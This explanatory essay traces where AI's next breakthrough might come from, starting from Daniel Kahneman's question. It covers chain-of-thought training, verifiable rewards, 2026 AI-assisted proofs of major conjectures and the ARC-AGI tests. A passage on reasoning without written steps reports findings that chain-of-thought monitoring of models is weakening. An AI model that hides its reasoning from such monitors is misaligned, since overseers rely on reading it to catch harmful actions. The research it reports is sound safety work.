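# Where the next breakthrough in AI may come from, and which tasks it would make easy

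## Kahneman's question and the background to it

Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence uses deep learning, a way of training software by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the software makes fewer errors on data. Deep learning does some tasks very well and others badly, and researchers have argued for years over whether doing the others well will take more deep learning or a different method. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002 for his work on human judgment, asked, "Where will the next breakthrough in AI come from ..."

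Kahneman's question appears in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, the record of a meeting of scientists, philosophers and writers in Morris, Connecticut. Edge, an online forum founded by the literary agent John Brockman, lists the event under April 15, 2019 (Edge, 2019). Kahneman did not attend, and his contribution appears under the heading "In absentia".

Kahneman spends most of the paragraph complaining about sceptics. He recalled that in the 1950s someone asked his teacher, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whether computers would ever understand language. Bar-Hillel said "Never", then explained that he meant at least 50 years. Kahneman thought claims about what AI "cannot do" had the same flaw. They are trivial if they are about the present, which will not last, and nobody has defended them as claims about the next 30 years. He added that two brilliant people had brought on the "AI winter",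 a slump in funding and interest, by proving what a one-layer perceptron could not do.

The perceptron in that last example is an early kind of neural network. The one-layer version has a single layer of adjustable numbers between input and output. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such a network cannot compute some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The proof was correct, but it does not apply to a network with one more layer. Kahneman's history is too neat, because funders had other disappointments at the time, but the example still shows that a true statement about the limits of one design is little evidence about the next design.

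Kahneman did not answer his own question, and he consistently avoided making forecasts. Mind Matters (2021) quotes an interview in which he said he had "learned never to make forecasts". In *Daniel Kahneman*, a later podcast interview with Joseph Walker, he said that forecasting how AI will develop "makes very little sense" and cited a Hebrew saying that prophecy was given to fools.

Kahneman refused to predict how or when AI would advance, but he was quite sure where it would end up. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, remarks he made at a 2017 conference, Kahneman (2019) saw no reason to set limits on what AI can do. He argued that the brain is a computer made of meat, noisy and very efficient, with no magic in it, so it is hard to imagine what only humans could do once AI has enough data. He also told Walker that teams of a human and an AI at about the same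 level would be unstable, because AI systems can pool their experience and will soon pull ahead. In *3 Questions with Daniel Kahneman, Author of Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Moses, 2022), he made the same point with chess. Garry Kasparov had expected grandmasters working with computers to beat everyone, but a few years later AlphaZero, a program with no human chess knowledge, outplayed both grandmasters and older chess programs.

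The argument from the brain gives reason to think that some physical machine can do whatever people do, but not that a neural network trained on data can. The question about the next breakthrough arises because the argument leaves that open.

### Two kinds of thinking

Kahneman's remarks about AI rely on a distinction that his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous, between System 1 thinking, which is fast and effortless, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and takes effort. He explained it with two arithmetic problems in *Daniel Kahneman*, a January 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Most people know the answer to 2 + 2 immediately. When they are asked for 27 times 14, perhaps the method comes to mind, but they still have to multiply 27 by 10 to get 270 and 27 by 4 to get 108, remember both results, and add them to get 378.

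The effort is measurable. In his 2011 lecture *Two Systems in the Mind*, Kahneman (2012) said that the pupil's area grows by about half while a person works on a sum like 17 times 24. He advised against trying such a sum while turning left into traffic, because attention is limited and the sum uses most of it.

Much of System 1 is learned skill rather than instinct. People acquire skills like driving or speaking slowly and then use them without effort. When a chess master looks at a board, only strong moves come to mind.

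In the lecture, Kahneman called the two systems "fictitious characters" that do not occupy distinct parts of the brain. He apologized to his colleagues for the terms, but kept them because people find it easier to think about agents than about abstract types of process. He told Moses that the split has nothing to do with the brain's two hemispheres.

*Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) reports a January 2017 talk in which Kahneman applied the distinction to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before. He called Go "a game of intuition", much less a matter of rules than chess, and said AI seemed to be imitating the intuitive skills of System 1. He found this remarkable because System 2 works more by logic, and logic is "much easier to program than programming intuition". The history of the field supports this. As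 he later told Fridman, people had expected reasoning to be hard and seeing to be easy, but then found that proving theorems was fairly straightforward and vision was tremendously complicated.

The System 1 label fits only part of AlphaGo. Its neural networks quickly picked out promising moves, but the program also searched ahead through many possible continuations, which looks more like System 2. Kahneman seems to have become wary of equating neural networks with System 1 and rule-based symbolic software with System 2. His talk at *AI Debate 2*, a 2020 online event moderated by the psychologist Gary Marcus, was titled "System 1 is not non-symbolic". Language is made of symbols, and he had told Fridman that System 1 understands language and does most of our talking. So "deep learning is System 1" is best taken as a loose comparison.

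### How deep learning works

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a rule to the total, such as turning any negative total into zero. The last layer's output is the network's answer. A network with many layers is called "deep".

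Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and a training program changes them in a loop:

1. Put an example through the network and read off the answer.
2. Compare it with the right answer, using a formula that gives a single number for the error.
3. Work out for every weight whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the error, and how steeply.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.
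5. Go on to the next examples, and repeat, often millions of times.

In symbols, the fourth step replaces each weight *w* by *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope from the third step and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has only one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. If the input is 2 and *w* starts at 3, the network gives 6. The right answer is 10, so the error, measured as the square of the difference, is 16. The slope is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. With *η* at 0.05, *w* becomes 3.8, the network gives 7.6, and the error drops to 5.76. More rounds bring *w* close to 5. Large networks do the same with billions of weights at once.

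People fit models to training examples so that the models will generalize, that is, perform well on cases unlike those in the training data. Many complaints about deep learning are fundamentally that it doesn't generalize far enough.

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so it is about 1.6 if "Paris" got 0.2 and about 0.1 if "Paris" got 0.9. The correct token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use as much of the web as they can collect. This first and largest stage is called pretraining. Developers then train the model further to make it useful, partly on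 examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Most language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its main mechanism, attention, lets the calculation at each point in a text draw on whichever other parts of the text are relevant.

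Such a model can hold information in its weights or in its context. The weights store what the model learned in training, and they normally stay fixed once people start using it. The context is the text and other input that the model can use in one session. If a user mentions her office's new address, the model can use it for the rest of the session because it is in the context. The weights have not changed, so a new session starts without the address unless other software has saved it and adds it to the new context.

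How much a model can learn from its context is disputed. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a trained language model as a collection of "millions of potentially useful mini text-processing programs", and holds that examples in the context only retrieve a program the model already has. On this view, context can give a model new facts for the length of a session, but hardly a new skill.

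### What counts as a breakthrough

Kahneman did not define "breakthrough", but his word "easily" is a good guide. For his question, a breakthrough is a method that makes a class of tasks cheap and reliable when earlier methods handled them poorly at any affordable scale. A single spectacular result does not qualify if it took a fortune and a hundred failed attempts. Running an old method on more computers does not qualify either, because the old method could already do the job with enough money. It is hard to tell at the time whether an old method only needs more computers, because affordable scale keeps growing and a method that looks hopeless at one budget sometimes works at ten times that budget.

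The definition deliberately covers any method that makes a class of tasks easy, including a new way of using deep learning. Kahneman's question could naturally be read more narrowly, as asking for a replacement for deep learning. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. They are still neural networks, so on the narrower reading there has been no breakthrough since he asked, although they may already be one under the definition used here.

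Kahneman does not seem to have insisted on replacing neural networks. Fridman told him that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expected their pattern matching to start looking like System 2 without much change in design. Fridman himself thought that neural networks would hit a limit. (Swell AI's *Transcript for Daniel Kahneman* attributes this view to Fridman, but some transcripts do not mark the speakers, so it could be mistaken for Kahneman's.) Kahneman was surprised that LeCun expected reasoning and causality from the current designs. But when Fridman suggested that neural networks would still be a huge part of the final answer, Kahneman called that very likely, "because pattern matching is so much of what's going on".

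### What Kahneman thought was missing

In the same conversation Kahneman said what he thought deep learning lacked. Until someone supplied it, he said, the results would be "marvelous and very exciting, but limited". He was speaking in January 2020, when language models were far weaker than they are now, so his list is a record of where the gaps appeared to be at that time. He mentioned these abilities at various points in the interview:

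- Reasoning. Deep learning matched patterns and anticipated what would come next, and he saw no System 2 in it. This item has aged the worst.
- Learning from a few examples. Here he credited Marcus, who had pointed out that children need two or three examples where a machine needs a million. Kahneman guessed that a machine would need some expectations built in before it could learn that fast, and he had not heard of anyone who had managed it.
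- Perception, and knowing what one's actions will do. Translation programs did a very good job, he said, yet they "really don't know what they're talking about", because their words had no tie to anything the program had perceived or done. He was not sure that a machine needs a body, since even a completely paralyzed person could learn a lot by perceiving. But he noted that babies learn by moving their hands and finding out what follows. He also thought driving probably much harder than Go, which is endlessly complicated but tightly constrained, while the real world has fewer constraints and more surprises.
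- Causality. In people this belongs partly to System 1, which is another place where the comparison with deep learning breaks down. His 2011 lecture has an example: anyone who reads the words "banana" and "vomit" side by side will, for a short while, feel that bananas cause sickness. The mind supplies a cause without being asked, and in this case a wrong one. Deep learning, as he saw it in 2020, had no notion of cause to get wrong.
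- Recognizing a problematic situation and calling for a human, which he thought could not be easy for a machine that did not understand the problem.

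## How machines learned to reason in steps

Reasoning came first on Kahneman's list of what deep learning lacked, and it has changed the most since. A month before Kahneman spoke to Fridman, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, gave a talk called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning" at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Bengio wanted networks that could think slowly and deliberately, and he doubted that making existing ones bigger would be enough. He proposed new designs in which a network would attend to a few concepts at a time and combine them in new ways. Researchers later achieved much of what he wanted with ordinary transformers.

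The first step required changing only the prompt, not the model's weights. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, before each question. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school math word problems from about 18% to 57%. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer became known as a "chain of thought". Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were often unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%.

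Prompting can only use reasoning patterns that a model has already learned. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 and 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a surprisingly simple method for training a similar model, R1. One version, R1-Zero, learned from rewards alone in this stage of training, without worked solutions, and its AIME score rose from about 16% to 71%.

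### Training on answers that a program can check

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means that a program can compute the reward. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of separate solutions to the same problem, say eight. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
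2. The checking program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the solution's "advantage".
4. The training program adjusts the weights. Every token in a solution with a positive advantage becomes a little more likely in its place, and every token in a solution with a negative advantage a little less likely.
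5. The model gets another problem.

In DeepSeek's version, the advantage of a solution with reward *r* is (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the group's mean reward and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around the mean. If 2 of the 8 solutions are correct, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct solution gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so if 6 of the 8 are correct, each correct solution gets about +0.58 and each wrong one gets about −1.73.

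If all 8 solutions fail or all 8 succeed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 8 tries in about 92% of groups (0.99⁸), so nearly all of that computing is wasted. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1 group in 100 is all correct or all incorrect. This is why developers look for problems that the model solves some of the time, and why the method needs a good pretrained model, since a network with random weights would never produce a correct solution to reward.

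The feedback is crude because every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including those in a wrong turn that the model later corrected. But over many thousands of problems, helpful habits appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to recheck its work and start again when an approach failed, though DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit directly.

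### Why longer thinking helps, and what it costs

A standard transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, one pass through its layers. To answer Kahneman's 27 times 14 with 378 straight away, the network has to do both multiplications and the addition within a pass or two. If it writes 270 and 108 first, it can use attention to retrieve them, and each remaining step is easy. The chain of thought gives the network more computation and somewhere to keep its intermediate results.

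More steps also mean more chances to go wrong, so length alone isn't enough. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it rereads its work and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and the chance of a correct solution rises to about 90%. Real errors aren't this regular, but the example shows why rechecking matters so much.

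Another way to improve accuracy is to sample many solutions and take the most common answer. OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose from 74% with one sample per problem to 83% with 64 samples, which took 64 times as much computing.

Long chains are also expensive. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning where 200 would do costs about 100 times as much to run, and the user waits about 100 times as long because the model writes tokens one at a time. Attention adds somewhat to both the expense and the wait, because it compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Longer reasoning also can't supply a fact, such as someone's phone number, that is in neither the weights nor the context.

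### Does the training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after this training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. The trained models did much better with one try, but the base models usually overtook them with hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but that the model also loses some others.

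If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 1% chance on each try therefore has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

An invented example shows how the curves cross. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. With one try per problem, the base model solves about 1 and the trained model about 54. With 256 tries per problem, the base model solves about 92 and the trained model 60.

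One objection is that a model can succeed by lucky guessing when *k* is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if the answer was right and another language model judged the steps to be right too. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on AIME problems even at large *k*.

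Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics, which base models have already seen a lot of. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The base model never solved some of the puzzles, however many tries it got, but the trained model solved nearly all of those. The gains were smallest where the base model was already good, and on some mathematics tasks they saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had described.

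A third group, Lifan Yuan and colleagues, studied how a new skill might arise. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), they taught a model a set of made-up functions that rearrange text, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model then handled longer combinations it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

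That result suggests the dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. If a base model gets each step of a 100-step task right half the time, its chance of finishing is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰. The solution is "already there" in the sense that its probability isn't zero, but nobody will ever sample it. If training raises each step to 99%, the model finishes 37% of the time, and it seems wrong to deny that it has gained an ability.

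A model that improves from one success in 100 tries to 90 in 100 can do the task "easily", to use Kahneman's word, wherever the skill came from. The dispute over the source of the skill matters more for how far the method can go. If Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining limits what a model can do, and rewards only help it get closer to that limit.

### The mathematics of late 2026

The exam problems in these studies now look like a poor guide to the limits of machine reasoning. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

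The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann conjectured that, apart from a family of well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points on a single line. As MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains, this tightly limits the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. The error can't grow much faster than the square root of that number. For example, the estimate for primes below a million is about 130 higher than the actual count of 78,498, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

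On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of the company's model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had compared the theorem with the accepted formal statement of the hypothesis and run several independently written checkers on the proof.

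The proof also covers a generalization to a family of related functions. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed his own checks. Understanding them will take much longer. The written form runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

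*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account in which Claude worked repeatedly on the problem for months under expert guidance. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

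Twelve days later Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which it credits to an internal Claude model. The problem is about operators, rules that move the points of a space in a linear way. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. The model showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three checkers, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces.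 Mathematicians already had counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces, so an error in the theorem's statement could have reduced it to a known result.

Two days after that, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture was that if a smooth four-dimensional space can be stretched and bent into an ordinary sphere, it can also be turned into one without creases along the way. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) explains that Stephen Smale, Michael Freedman and Grigori Perelman had already settled the related questions in other dimensions and the version that allows creases, so only this one remained.

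OpenAI's papers reach the result by two routes, and a Lean proof covers one of them. Morrison, who helped invent the tools behind the other route, has started a project to formalize it in Lean too (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers also extend the result from the single counterexample in the Lean proof to infinitely many such spheres.

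None of these theorems shows on its own that research mathematics has become easy for AI. Solving a single problem through months of work with an expert is a spectacular result, but it isn't a reliable method that takes little effort. A batch of 377 results that OpenAI released in October is better evidence that AI can do this work with little effort, because most of them, as Torres notes, came from a single prompt. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts the number of problems the model tried at about 4,000, so it produced results on fewer than one in ten. That success rate is astonishing for open problems, but far from reliable.

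### Reasoning without written steps

Recent models can also do a lot of reasoning without writing any of it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which models answered mathematics problems without showing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models could only solve problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

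*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported something similar in September, when safety researchers thought Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

Pretraining is part of the explanation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design also improve reasoning without written steps. The finding about perplexity matters to the dispute over new ability because it means that pretraining keeps adding reasoning skill,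 whatever reinforcement learning does afterwards.

Astra's results don't fit very well with the idea that a reasoning model has Kahneman's two systems, with the single pass through the network as System 1 and the written chain as System 2. A problem that takes a strong student 40 minutes is System 2 work for a person, but the model needs no written steps to solve it. The model may still work in steps, because each layer of the network works on the output of the one before, but nobody can read those steps. Kahneman's account of System 1 as learned skill fits the results better, since a larger or better-trained network seems able to do in a single pass what an older one had to write out.

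The written chain of thought is an imperfect record of the computation inside the model. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that the match between the two sometimes improves early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, depending heavily on the training data. The match matters for safety because developers read the chains to catch models that are about to do something harmful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that allow such monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

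### A gap that closed inside deep learning

In 2020, Kahneman and Bengio reasonably doubted that existing designs would learn to reason. Ordinary transformers did learn, once the training signal changed and models could use more computing on each answer. Anyone who says today that fixing some other weakness requires replacing deep learning has to explain why that weakness differs from the earlier inability to reason.

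Some researchers accept this but think the gap closed only where answers can be checked. Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 chain-of-thought paper, made a version of this argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He proposed that how easily developers can train AI to do a task depends on how easily they can verify the result. Verification is easier when there is an objective answer and checking it is quick, cheap and reliable. Mathematics and code meet these conditions very well, but advice on whether to change careers does not, since no program can score it and the outcome may take ten years to appear. The arithmetic of the training method supports Wei's argument, because without a reward there are no advantages to compute and the model's weights don't change.

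Habits such as rechecking might carry over from tasks with a checkable answer to tasks without one, and there is some evidence that they do, at least when the tasks are similar. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different proof of the generalized hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note that several people had contacted him about problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models. The draft was ordinary mathematical prose that no program could have scored. But mistakes in mathematics are hard to dispute once someone points them out, and career advice is much less similar to tasks with a checkable answer.

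## Learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples

Kahneman's second complaint was that a child needs two or three examples where a machine needs a million. Two months earlier, François Chollet, who wrote the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, had published "On the Measure of Intelligence" along with a set of puzzles. Chollet thought AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks. With enough training data, a developer can make a system good at almost any fixed task, so a high score may only show how much data the developer used. A program that has played millions of games of Go can beat every human player and still be unable to learn a simple new game that a child picks up in five minutes. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it got.

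A test of this ability needs tasks unlike any in the training data, because otherwise a system can solve them by recall. Chollet's puzzles also assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide, or that a shape can be symmetrical or enclose another. This knowledge is probably close to the built-in expectations that Kahneman thought a fast learner would need.

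### The three ARC-AGI tests

The puzzles are now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an easy made-up puzzle, with R for red, G for gray and a dot for black:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Example 3          Test
R . .    R R R     . . .    . G .     . . .    . . .     G . . .
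. . . -> . . .     . . . -> . G .     . . . -> . . .     . . . . -> ?
. . .    . . .     . G .    . G .     . R .    R R R     . . . .
```

. . . .
```

In example 1, a colored cell in a corner fills its row. In example 2, a gray cell that isn't in a corner fills its column. The direction could depend on the cell's color or on whether the cell is in a corner. In example 3, a red cell that isn't in a corner fills its row, so the direction depends on color. The test cell is gray and in a left corner, so the answer is a gray column down the left side. Copying the most similar example would give the wrong answer, because the only other corner cell fills its row.

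People spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests and a yearly contest. Language models did badly at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, though OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning per puzzle, and people spend about five minutes on each.

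ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to find out how to move, what happens on meeting a guard and how the patrols behave, and then plan a route. *Memento 3* (2026) describes the last level of another game, ls20, where fog hides everything except the player's surroundings, so the player never sees the whole state of the game at once.

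The score depends on how many actions the AI takes in the game; thinking doesn't count. If a good first-time human player needs *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a maximum of 1.15. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. Suppose a game has five levels that each take a person 10 actions, and an AI finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%, even though it finished three of the five levels.

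### How programs find the rule

The oldest approach is program synthesis, which means searching for a program that reproduces the examples. For the puzzle above it could go like this:

1. Start with a library of operations such as "fill the row", "fill the column" and "check the color".
2. Combine them into candidate programs, starting with the shortest.
3. Run each candidate on the three example inputs and throw it away if any output is wrong.
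4. Run a surviving program on the test grid.

The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 10 billion five-step ones. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, searched this way and scored about 20%. Better guidance helps a lot. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system by Case and Danger that guides the search with hand-written pattern detectors and no neural network. It prefers the program that describes the examples most compactly, and it costs almost nothing to run. A language model can also guide the search by writing the candidates. A system called SOAR trains the model on its own earlier search attempts, and ARC Prize credits it with up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

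Training at test time instead changes a network's weights using the puzzle's own examples. Three examples are far too few for ordinary training, so the program makes more. Rotating every grid by 90 degrees, or swapping two colors throughout, produces a new puzzle with known answers. The program can also hide one example's output and train the network to produce it from the other examples. This method won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A team at Nvidia won in 2025 with a similar system, NVARC, which also trained on many artificial puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, skipped pretraining and trained a small transformer on the practice puzzles and the test puzzles' examples, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card.

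In a repair loop, a language model writes a program, other software runs it on the examples and reports what went wrong, and the model tries again, all without any change to its weights. The examples check the model's work, as verifiable rewards do in training, but a program may reproduce every example and still have the wrong rule. With only the first two examples above, the rule about corners would have passed. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that a system by the startup Poetiq got 75% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles by putting its own reasoning procedure around GPT-5.2.

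The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, puts the repair loop inside a very small network. The network keeps a draft answer and a separate scratch state. In each round it updates the scratch state several times, then uses it to revise the draft. Reusing the same few layers allows a long calculation without a large network. Training compares each draft with the right answer, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has.

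| System | Method | Weights in the network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot (Case and Danger) | program synthesis | none | – | 13% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| Small transformer (Vakde) | training at test time | not given | 44% | 7% | $0.67 for all of ARC-AGI-1 |
| Tiny Recursive Model (ARC Prize) | repeated small network | 7 million | 45% | 8% | – |
| NVARC (*ARC-AGI-3*) | training at test time | 4 billion | – | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
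| Poetiq (The Decoder) | repair loop | undisclosed | – | 75% | under $8 per puzzle |

These scores aren't strictly comparable, because NVARC's is from private puzzles, while AlexNot's and Poetiq's are from public ones. Still, a network with 7 million weights solves nearly half of ARC-AGI-1, which is remarkable given that GPT-4o got 5%, although the network can't do anything else. It also isn't clear how much the recursion helps, since Vakde's ordinary transformer, which was also trained on the test puzzles' examples, does about as well.

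Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard, higher than either method had scored alone.

### How the third test fell

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A couple of months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September OpenAI's next flagship scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do in a test.

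Neither harness tells the model anything about the games. They differ in what the model can remember:

- With the standard harness, the model gets the new grid after each action, along with a record of earlier moves and the notes it chose to write. The harness discards the private reasoning that led to each move. In the version that OpenAI examined in July, it also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so that leaves room for about 40 grids. After that, the model can't see the early moves that taught it what the keys do, and has to rely on its notes.
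- With the provider adapter, OpenAI's own system keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary and carries on, which OpenAI calls compaction.

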